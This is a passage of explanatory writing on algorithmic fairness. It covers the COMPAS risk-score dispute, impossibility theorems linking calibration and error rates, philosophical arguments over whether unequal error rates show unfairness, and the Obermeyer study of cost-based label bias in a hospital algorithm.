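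Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists' statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates. The company preferred to measure how often a flag was correct. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flags were correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so flags were about equally reliable for both groups and, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. A judge deciding whether to release someone knows the score but not whether that person will reoffend, which is a good reason to care about this figure. Chouldechova reports that other critics, Flores and colleagues, found that COMPAS also satisfied calibration.

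The two sides' figures are both correct and do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. ProPublica calculated the share of Black defendants not arrested again who had been flagged (805 of 1,795). Predictive parity uses the share of flagged Black defendants who were arrested again (1,369 of 2,174).

Northpointe also complained that a score of 5 was too low to count as a flag. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the company's manual says medium scores attract supervisors' interest. It adds that the gap widened when only scores of 8 or more were counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

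ProPublica also misinterpreted the likelihood ratio, which is a group's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score should raise the estimated chance of reoffending above the group's base rate, which was higher for Black defendants.

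### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova's formula shows why the two sides could not both get what they wanted, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. Then pN people have the outcome. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

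FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is why, in the earlier example of a tool that screened two groups of 1,000 people, the false positive rate was 20% for the group with a 50% base rate and 5% for the group with a 20% base rate.

If the flags are equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the formula implies that the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the flags are never wrong, in which case the false positive rate is zero in both. The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County the base rates explain.

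| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |

If only the first factor had differed, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but it was 1.9 times as high. Flags on Black defendants were slightly more likely to be correct, which narrowed the gap. But among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, which widened the gap by more.

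A gap of this size was not inevitable, although ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the disparity "arises inevitably from the test's design". The direction of the gap also depended partly on the designer's choices. A designer could in principle have equalised the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, but only by missing a larger share of rearrests among Black defendants than among white defendants.

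Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. A tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people with the outcome, and the same average score in each group for people without it.

The core of the argument is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives

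y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0. This requires perfect prediction, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 100% and everyone else scoring 0%. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, although that would be useless for making decisions.

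Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can almost meet the conditions only if its predictions are almost perfect or the groups have almost equal base rates. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid it.

### How much of the dispute was about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, although it appeared to be about formulas. Northpointe's reply supports their argument. According to ProPublica, the company called the neglect of base rates "an error in judgment", as if its opponents had made a statistical mistake. But someone can know the base rates and still think that defendants who would not reoffend should have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their race.

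Some of the dispute was technical, however. The misread likelihood ratio was a plain mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a bigger one that both sides had missed. To follow everyone for two years, ProPublica needed to drop anyone scored after 1 April 2014. It dropped those who had not been arrested again but kept 998 who had, so the data included about 40% more rearrested people than it should have. This raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36% to 45%.

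The effects of the mistake can be worked out without any view about justice, and they are larger for Northpointe's preferred measure than for ProPublica's. Removing the extra people cannot change the false positive rate, which includes only people who were not arrested again, and Barenstein found that it hardly changes the false negative rate. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. But removing them lowers the share of flags that were correct, so the 63% and 59% figures are both too high.

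The two sides could also have shared values but disagreed about facts. Someone who believes that Black defendants actually reoffend more often and someone who believes that police are quicker to arrest them may draw opposite conclusions from the same base rates. Jacobs and Wallach are right that the central disagreement is about values, since people would still disagree over which rate should be equal even if every calculation were correct. But some arguments about metrics have factual answers, so not all of them are arguments about values.

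Leben sets out several moral principles that could decide between the rates. Under one, designers are responsible mainly for what they intend. COMPAS was meant to produce labels, so on this view the labels should be equally reliable across groups, and gaps in error rates are foreseen side effects. This roughly fits Northpointe's position. Under another principle, what matters is whom a mistake makes worse off. Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing bias, applies this principle by comparing false positive rates when a flag leads to punishment and false negative rates when it leads to help. That would favour ProPublica's position when a flag keeps someone in jail. Leben objects that the principle would allow a large racial gap in how often dangerous prisoners are mistakenly set free, and overlooks the harm to the public.

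Leben also describes a libertarian principle, under which a tool need not reduce existing inequalities but should not enlarge them. A gap in error rates is acceptable if it is no bigger than the gap in base rates. COMPAS fails this seemingly lenient standard on ProPublica's counts, because the base rates differ by 12 percentage points while the false positive rates differ by 21 and the false negative rates by 20. The principle is open to doubt because it treats a group's rate of reoffending as something the group has contributed, like money invested in a business, and an individual defendant has not contributed the crimes of others.

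### A conflict within fairness or between ideas of it

Kleinberg and colleagues say their three conditions all seem to express the same general goal, that scores should work equally well regardless of group. If so, the theorem reveals a conflict within fairness, and almost every risk score will be unfair to someone.

The theorem proves only that three statistical conditions cannot all hold together. That makes fairness impossible only if fairness requires all three, and no mathematical proof can establish that it does. Philosophers such as Deborah Hellman, Robert Long and Brian Hedden have examined whether unequal error rates are unfair at all.

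Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, give a reason to think that the criteria express different ideas. They ask whether anyone would wish to belong to the other group, both before and after the tool classifies people. Beforehand, someone who intends to obey the law would want to be in whichever group has the lower false positive rate. Patty and Penn call the tool envy free if nobody has such a wish. Afterward, a flagged person might wish to be in the group whose flags are less often correct, since observers would then think less badly of them. The tool is prejudice free if nobody has that wish.

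They show that, for yes/no decisions, an envy-free tool must have equal error rates across groups if people's preferences don't depend on their group. Predictive parity, which they apply to both flagged and unflagged people, corresponds to being prejudice free. One attraction of equal error rates is that they give everyone the same incentive to behave well.

Beigang, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, likewise argues that the debate has confused two fairness problems that need different solutions, and that separating them resolves some of the paradoxes.

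Separating the ideas removes the conflict only for some people. Someone who cares only that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone loses nothing when error rates differ. But a defendant could reasonably want an equal chance of avoiding a flag and also want a flag they can't avoid to count against them no more than it would against anyone else. That defendant considers both part of fair treatment and must give up one of them when base rates are unequal.

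### What one has to believe about the data

Researchers have tried to make the hidden premises explicit. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, discusses a framework by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues that distinguishes two spaces. The construct space holds the information a decision-maker would ideally have, such as an applicant's intelligence, and the observed space holds the recorded proxies for it, such as an SAT score. A designer has to assume something about how the two are related, and Friedler and colleagues describe two opposed worldviews.

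The "what you see is what you get" assumption holds that people's relative positions in the records are roughly right. The "we're all equal" assumption holds that groups are essentially the same in the construct space, meaning the traits the records are supposed to measure, so a large difference between groups in the records shows that the observation process distorted the facts.

Suppose that 40% of northern applicants and 20% of southern applicants score above 80 in an entrance exam. On the first worldview, a college can fairly admit everyone who scores above 80, and raising the southern admission rate to 40% would turn away some northerners in favour of weaker southerners. On the second, the regions are equally able and the exam understates southerners' ability, so the same cut-off would discriminate against the south and equal admission rates would correct the bias.

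The worldviews do not correspond exactly to the criteria. Equalised odds treats the recorded outcomes as accurate, in line with the "what you see is what you get" worldview, even though this criterion is often grouped with demographic parity because both compare groups.

Both worldviews may also be wrong. The exam might account for half of the gap and worse schools for the rest, in which case a single cut-off would be too harsh on southerners and equal rates might overcorrect. If southerners with a score of 75 do as well at college as northerners with 85, the exam probably understates southerners' ability, though college grades may have distortions of their own. Some people accept "we're all equal" as a moral commitment because they think applicants should not suffer for circumstances they did not choose, and exam data cannot refute that commitment.

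### One principle behind several criteria

The principle of fair equality of chances treats the criteria as special cases of a single rule. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* states the principle as follows: among equally deserving people, the distribution of benefit or harm must be the same in every group.

distribution of benefit in group s at level d = distribution of benefit in group s′ at level d

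This has to hold for every level d and every pair of groups. "Deserving" here covers whatever can justify a difference in treatment, such as need, merit or a right. Economists' earlier models of equal opportunity allowed only effort to justify a difference, but *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) explains that even there "effort" stood for everything a person can be held morally accountable for.

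The rule yields different criteria depending on what counts as the benefit or harm and what counts as deserving it.

| Criterion | Benefit or harm | What justifies a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decision | Nothing, so everyone is equally deserving |
| Equalised odds | The decision | The outcome |
| Equal opportunity | The decision | The outcome, considering only people who have it |
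| Predictive parity | The outcome | The decision, considering only people who were flagged |
| Calibration within groups | The outcome | The score |

For calibration, the rule requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome frequency in each group. Requiring that frequency to match the score is an extra condition. The table omits individual fairness because the rule compares groups. The rule allows two equally deserving people to fare very differently as long as such differences even out between groups.

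Equalised odds makes intuitive sense when a grant is the benefit and need is what justifies receiving it. People in need should then have the same chance of a grant whatever their group, and so should people who are not in need. Predictive parity reverses these roles, treating the outcome as the benefit and the prediction as what justifies it. This suits some cases, though it can seem backwards at first. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which patients are well enough to go home. Staying well is what matters to patients, and being told that it is safe to leave gives them a claim to be safe. If 95% of the men sent home stay well but only 80% of the women do, the women have been treated unfairly.

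Applied to COMPAS, the rule gives ProPublica some support. Predictive parity follows only if the harm to defendants is their own rearrest and the flag is what justifies that harm, which is a strange description of someone kept in jail because of a flag. It is more natural to treat the flag as the harm, which leads to equalised odds. But equalised odds then needs the premise that a future arrest justifies detention now, and many people would reject the idea that anyone deserves to be locked up for something they have not yet done. Defenders of Northpointe could also reply that they value reliable flags because judges and the public need them, a reason that a rule about sharing benefits among defendants does not take into account.

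### Premises that researchers leave out

Cooper argues that fairness researchers rarely spell out moral choices of this kind. They state the mathematical assumptions behind a proof about an algorithm, because the proof holds only where those assumptions do, but their moral assumptions limit the result in the same way.

One of Cooper's two examples is a study by Srivastava and colleagues, who asked people which mathematical definition came closest to their idea of fairness. The researchers called their work descriptive, yet wrote that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in a given context. That follows only if people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. Cooper cites the long American argument over affirmative action as evidence that they do not agree, and suggests that the views of the people most affected might deserve more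 weight.

The other example is a paper by Dutta and colleagues on the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They proved that there is no trade-off under ideal conditions, and attributed the one seen in practice to noisier data about disadvantaged groups. They proposed collecting more information about those groups, which would improve predictions for them and leave everyone else's unchanged. Cooper accepts the mathematics but objects that they treat data collection as harmless. The authorities in the United States have long watched many of these groups, so the proposal would reduce a gap in accuracy by widening a gap in surveillance.

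Cooper recommends that researchers state their moral assumptions and then vary them to see whether the conclusion still holds, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. This is more modest than the "normative proof" Cooper calls for in the paper's title. Nobody can prove a moral premise in the way that Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem.

Whether COMPAS counts as biased depends on what fairness is taken to require. If defendants who do not reoffend should be equally likely to avoid a high-risk flag whatever their race, the tool was heavily biased against Black defendants. If a flag should be equally likely to be correct for each race, the tool was close to fair, with a small gap that disadvantaged white defendants. An auditor who reports either verdict without stating its premise leaves out the value judgment that decides it.

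## Whether unequal error rates show unfairness

In its case against COMPAS, ProPublica assumed that a gap in error rates between two groups is unfair, or at least a sign of unfairness. Many audits of automated systems rely on the same assumption. Legal scholars, philosophers and statisticians have since examined this assumption, and several have concluded that a system can treat everyone fairly and still produce large gaps.

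### Belief, action and the balance of errors

The law professor Deborah Hellman gives error rates a qualified defence in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute used measures suited to different tasks. Predictive parity concerns what to believe, because it bears on how much confidence a judge should place in a flag. Error rates concern what to do, and complaints of unfairness are usually about what people do.

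Belief alone does not settle what to do, because some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a bat found in a house has given a baby rabies, and still recommend the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability.

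False beliefs lead to unfair actions, so the two are not fully separate. The philosopher Robert Long points out in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that judges who don't know a score is less reliable for one group will detain its members on weaker evidence.

Hellman proposes comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate. An invented medical test, given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues, illustrates this.

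| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 6.5 | 0.14 |

A positive result is about equally reliable for both groups, but the test's errors are mostly false alarms about Greens and missed illness in Blues.

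Now suppose that the same numbers describe parole decisions. Hellman argues that a rule for acting on uncertain evidence can be stated as a level of confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or as a balance of errors, such as William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a better-than-even chance of guilt to convict black defendants, nobody would doubt that this was discrimination. Hellman contends that setting a different balance of errors for each race is the same discrimination in another form.

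But Hellman acknowledges that the ratio of errors also depends on who is being judged. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court should release almost all of them. The ratio of errors would differ greatly from the ratio among people arrested on strong evidence, even if the court applied the same standard to both groups. Unequal ratios therefore don't prove that two groups faced different standards.

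For this reason, Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves. The records behind the base rates may be wrong, for example because the police arrest members of one group more readily. Or the records may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If people abused as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts abuse against a prisoner may predict accurately, but it adds to the harm the abuser did to the prisoner. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. It gives the board a moral reason to hesitate, but doesn't prove that the board must ignore the information.

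### One threshold and unequal error rates

A group's risk distribution is the number of its members at each level of risk. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) explains that error rates depend on the shape of this distribution as well as on the standard a court applies.

Suppose a court knows everyone's exact chance of reoffending and detains anyone whose chance is at least 50%. It applies this rule to three groups of 100 people.

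| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 60 people at 10% | 80 people at 20% | 50 people at 20% |
| Above the threshold | 40 people at 60% | 20 people at 70% | 50 people at 90% |
| Would reoffend | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Detained but would not reoffend | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 16 of 70 = 23% | 6 of 70 = 9% | 5 of 45 = 11% |

Groups A and B have the same base rate and face the same threshold, but A's false positive rate is more than twice B's. More of A's members are above the threshold, and those members are closer to it, so more of the detentions in A are mistakes. Group C has a much higher base rate than A but less than half its false positive rate, which is a counterexample to Long's claim that under a uniform threshold the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate.

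Statisticians call the underlying problem infra-marginality. A court reveals its standard in how it treats marginal cases, the people just above or below the threshold. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the court treats marginal cases the same way in each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also ask which rule would serve the public best. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and c the cost of detaining someone, as a fraction of the cost of such a crime. Then

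average net benefit of detaining the defendant = p − c

This is positive whenever p is greater than c, so the best rule is a single threshold for everyone. Equalising false positive rates nearly always requires different thresholds for different groups. The court must then detain some people while releasing more dangerous people from another group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalizing false positive rates, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single risk threshold for everyone, equalizing the rates raised the estimated amount of violent crime by released defendants by 7%. Of the people detained, 14% were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. However, among defendants who were not later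 arrested for a violent crime, the single threshold detained 31% of the black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

These estimates date from 2017 and apply to one county and one model. A more accurate model could reduce the loss from equalising error rates, and a perfect one would eliminate it because there would be no errors to equalise. The estimates also treat rearrest as crime and every detention as equally harmful. The team selected defendants by a rule much like ProPublica's, so the sampling mistake that Barenstein found may affect these figures too.

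### Whether a wrongly flagged person has a complaint

Long goes further than Hellman's caveat and claims that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness. The argument relies on an example in which a teacher grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

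The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them by mistake. So 2 of the 20 students in Section 1 who deserve better than a B get one anyway (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

Long replies that Filbert's risk of error was 20%, the chance that any B is wrong, and that it would have been 20% in Section 1 too. The general argument has three premises:

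1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
2. If a gap gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint that the procedure was unfair.
3. If no member has such a complaint, the gap is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

The argument is weakest in its claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1. The 20% figure is the chance that a paper that received a B deserved an A. But Filbert believes his paper deserved an A, and papers that deserved an A received a B 40% of the time in his section and 10% of the time in Section 1. Patty and Penn's law-abiding person reasons in the same way when preferring to belong to the group with the lower false positive rate.

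Long could answer that the teacher ignores sections, so the same paper would have received the same grade in either one. This seems right, but the error rates still differed. Unless that was bad luck, the A papers in Section 2 must have been harder to recognise, so Filbert would gain by writing the kind of A paper that students in Section 1 typically write.

In a classroom this favours Long, since a student's section doesn't affect how they write. But race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how often the police stop them, so a black defendant who wishes to have been white may also be wishing for a different record. That would give the defendant a reason to prefer being in the other group, though the complaint may be against society rather than the tool.

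Long also argues that equalising false positive rates has implausible results. Suppose a county uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, but now more of them would receive money they were not meant to get. To equalise the rates, the county would have to refuse some black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk, which hardly seems fair. The example refutes the claim that unequal false positive rates are always unfair, but someone could still hold that they are unfair when a flag harms the person flagged.

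Long thinks the measure is appealing because it resembles a fair lottery. If the organisers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to join but have to exclude 30 of them, the men and women in that group should have the same chance of exclusion. A court can't run a lottery among harmless defendants because it doesn't know which defendants are harmless.

These arguments do not defend COMPAS. Long accepts that the harm from wrongful detentions can compound when many occur in one community, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. Long also says that abolishing most pretrial detention may well be the fairest option.

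### The coins and the rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) extends the attack to nearly every statistical criterion by checking which ones an obviously fair predictor violates. In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

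Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
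| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

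Each row corresponds to a proposed fairness criterion, and the predictor violates all ten. The only criterion it satisfies is calibration within groups, since coins labelled 0.75 land heads 75% of the time in either room. The gaps between the rooms arise because room B has more coins near 0.5, which are hard to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain these gaps, since the base rates are equal. The predictor doesn't use the room in making its predictions, and no other method could be expected to do better.

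If the predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The example doesn't need to be realistic, because a single fair system that violates a criterion shows that fairness doesn't require it. Hedden adds that the result also holds without coins. If someone assigned real defendants to two rooms at random and scored them with a calibrated tool, the error rates could differ between the rooms, but nobody would have been treated unfairly because of their room.

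The case doesn't prove that calibration is either necessary or sufficient for fairness. It only fails to rule out calibration as a requirement, and Hedden thinks calibration probably isn't sufficient. The case also concerns predictions, so a court could still use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. Hedden accepts, too, that violating the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

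The obvious objection to the coin case is that it compares rooms, which don't matter to anyone. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the traits a tool relies on. A critic could therefore require equal error rates only between groups with such a history, and the coin case would not refute that requirement. But the critic would then need to explain why a gap in error rates that is harmless between rooms is unfair between races. If the explanation is the history of oppression, the unfairness may lie in that history, and the gap may only be a symptom of it.

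Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi object that Hedden's predictor needs data only about the person's own coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from what other people did, according to a summary of their paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They conclude that the coin case doesn't settle whether the criteria are necessary for systems that use other people's data in this way.

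In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher thinks a small change to the case answers this objection. He supposes that all the coins from a factory run have the same bias, and that each coin's label is based on how earlier coins from its run landed. The predictions then rely on data from other coins, but nothing seems unfair. This meets the objection as stated, but two people with the same age and arrest record may not be alike in the way that coins from one run are.

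### Whether calibration does any better

Calibration held in the coin case, but a discriminatory tool can satisfy it too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose score is 30% or more. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40% based on their arrest records, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only black defendants are detained. In a similar practice known as redlining, American lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood in order to refuse loans to creditworthy members of minorities.

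People often defend calibration on the grounds that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score may be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's invented example, a white 20-year-old woman called Emily has a score of 8. Among people with that score, the chance of the outcome is:

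- 80% for white people
- 80% for 20-year-olds
- 67.5% for women
- 70% for white 20-year-old women

The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and a judge can't use calibration to determine which figure applies to Emily. This is the reference class problem, a long-standing puzzle in probability theory about which group's frequency to use for an individual. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. The problem doesn't arise in Hedden's case, because the people in it have no features except a coin and a room.

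Hu's argument weakens the case for calibration as the one criterion that guarantees equal treatment of individuals. It weakens the case for error rates as well, since each group Emily belongs to also has a different false positive rate. But Hu doesn't conclude that calibration is worthless, and a judge would still want to know if a score of 8 meant very different things for black and white defendants.

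Benjamin Eva proposed a less demanding criterion called base rate tracking:

average score in group A − average score in group B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Under this criterion, if 30% of one group and 20% of another default on loans, the groups' average risk scores should be ten percentage points apart. Hedden's predictor meets it, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. Every calibrated tool also meets it, because the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. But a tool that gave the safest people in each group the highest risk scores could meet it too, because the criterion compares only averages.

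Eva accepts some errors that cancel out within a group. In one of his examples, an insurer's score overstates the risk of older drivers with good credit, relative to younger ones, and understates the risk of older drivers with bad credit. Eva considers the score fair to older drivers overall, but Hu replies that this is little consolation to the older driver with good credit.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tool can't satisfy even the weaker criterion, base rate tracking, together with equalised odds except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) has since identified a different weakening of calibration, called spanning, that is compatible with equalised odds in non-trivial cases. The conflict therefore depends partly on how strictly one states each criterion,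 but neither result settles whether fairness requires either of them.

Beigang tries to reconcile equalised odds with predictive parity by comparing people in one group with matched people in the other, so that differences in the make-up of the groups don't affect the result. Fleisher objects that the matching relies on idealised assumptions that real data often won't meet. Matching also requires deciding who counts as similar, which is the same difficulty that individual fairness faces.

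Fleisher offers a counterexample to both calibration and base rate tracking. A city scores houses from 1 to 10 on whether they need lead paint removed, and black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. Because removal is cheap and lead can poison children, the city gives every house a 10. This violates calibration, because the same score corresponds to different risks for black and white owners, and it violates base rate tracking, because the average scores are equal although the base rates are not. But the city has treated nobody unfairly. A defender of calibration might reply that a 10 given to every house isn't a prediction, and that the city could have published calibrated risks and still removed the paint from every house.

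### A definition or a piece of evidence

Fleisher proposes that statistical criteria provide only evidence about fairness, which other facts can outweigh or explain away. If unequal error rates were the definition of unfairness, any gap would prove unfairness and equal rates would prove fairness, which the cases above make hard to believe. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, but an innocent person may leave fingerprints and a murderer may wear gloves.

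A gap in error rates is stronger evidence of unfairness when unfair tools are much more likely than fair ones to show it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a tool is as likely to be unfair as fair. If 95% of unfair tools and 90% of fair ones would show a gap, finding one raises the chance of unfairness only from 50% to 51%. This is roughly what happens when groups have very different risk distributions. If the groups have similar risk distributions, and a gap would appear in 80% of unfair tools but only 10% of fair ones, finding one raises the chance to 89%.

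A gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness in the algorithm or in the society around it. Fleisher regards the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates as strong evidence of unfairness, enough to outweigh the tool's calibration, because a fair criminal justice system would produce roughly equal rates. Hedden and Long could agree that something is unfair but blame policing or poverty rather than the algorithm. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would also need to examine the thresholds, the information the tool uses about each group, and the reasons the base rates differ.

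Equal error rates can also mislead. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

Treating a gap as evidence also changes how one should respond to it. A developer could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates by raising the scores of white defendants, which would help no black defendant. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence without changing what it was evidence of. If the gap arose because the tool had poor information about one group, better information could shrink it by removing the cause. But if it arose because the police arrest one group more readily, adjusting the scores would leave the arrests unchanged and make the problem harder to see.

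## How the outcome label and the group categories shape the result

Every error rate depends on a record of what happened, and ProPublica's figures for COMPAS used new arrests. Some defendants counted as false positives may have committed crimes without getting caught, and some counted as true positives may have been innocent. If such mistakes are more common in one group's records than in another's, the gap between the groups' error rates will be wrong even if it is calculated correctly.

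In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) call this problem label bias. It arises when people can't observe the outcome they care about and rely instead on a record that systematically differs from it. For example, courts use arrest records to measure crime, and hospitals use spending records to measure illness.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

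Many American hospitals and insurers give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use algorithms to choose candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

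The team had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. The records included the algorithm's scores and inputs as well as each patient's later bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

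The algorithm did not use race. The gap arose because its designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. They usually do, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice.

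The scores were roughly calibrated as predictions of cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Comparing selection rates wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the hospital selected automatically, so the algorithm might even have seemed to favour them.

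To see how selection would change without the gap in sickness, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match this, because the simulation used illnesses that an algorithm would have had to predict.

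A more realistic test came from three new models that the team trained in the same way, changing only what they predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
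| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could understate how sick Black patients are. The right label also depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that wanted only to reduce its spending could defend predicting cost, although Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing emergencies. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the findings on its own data for 3.7 million patients, then worked with the team on a label that combined health and cost. The new label reduced the excess illness among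 Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

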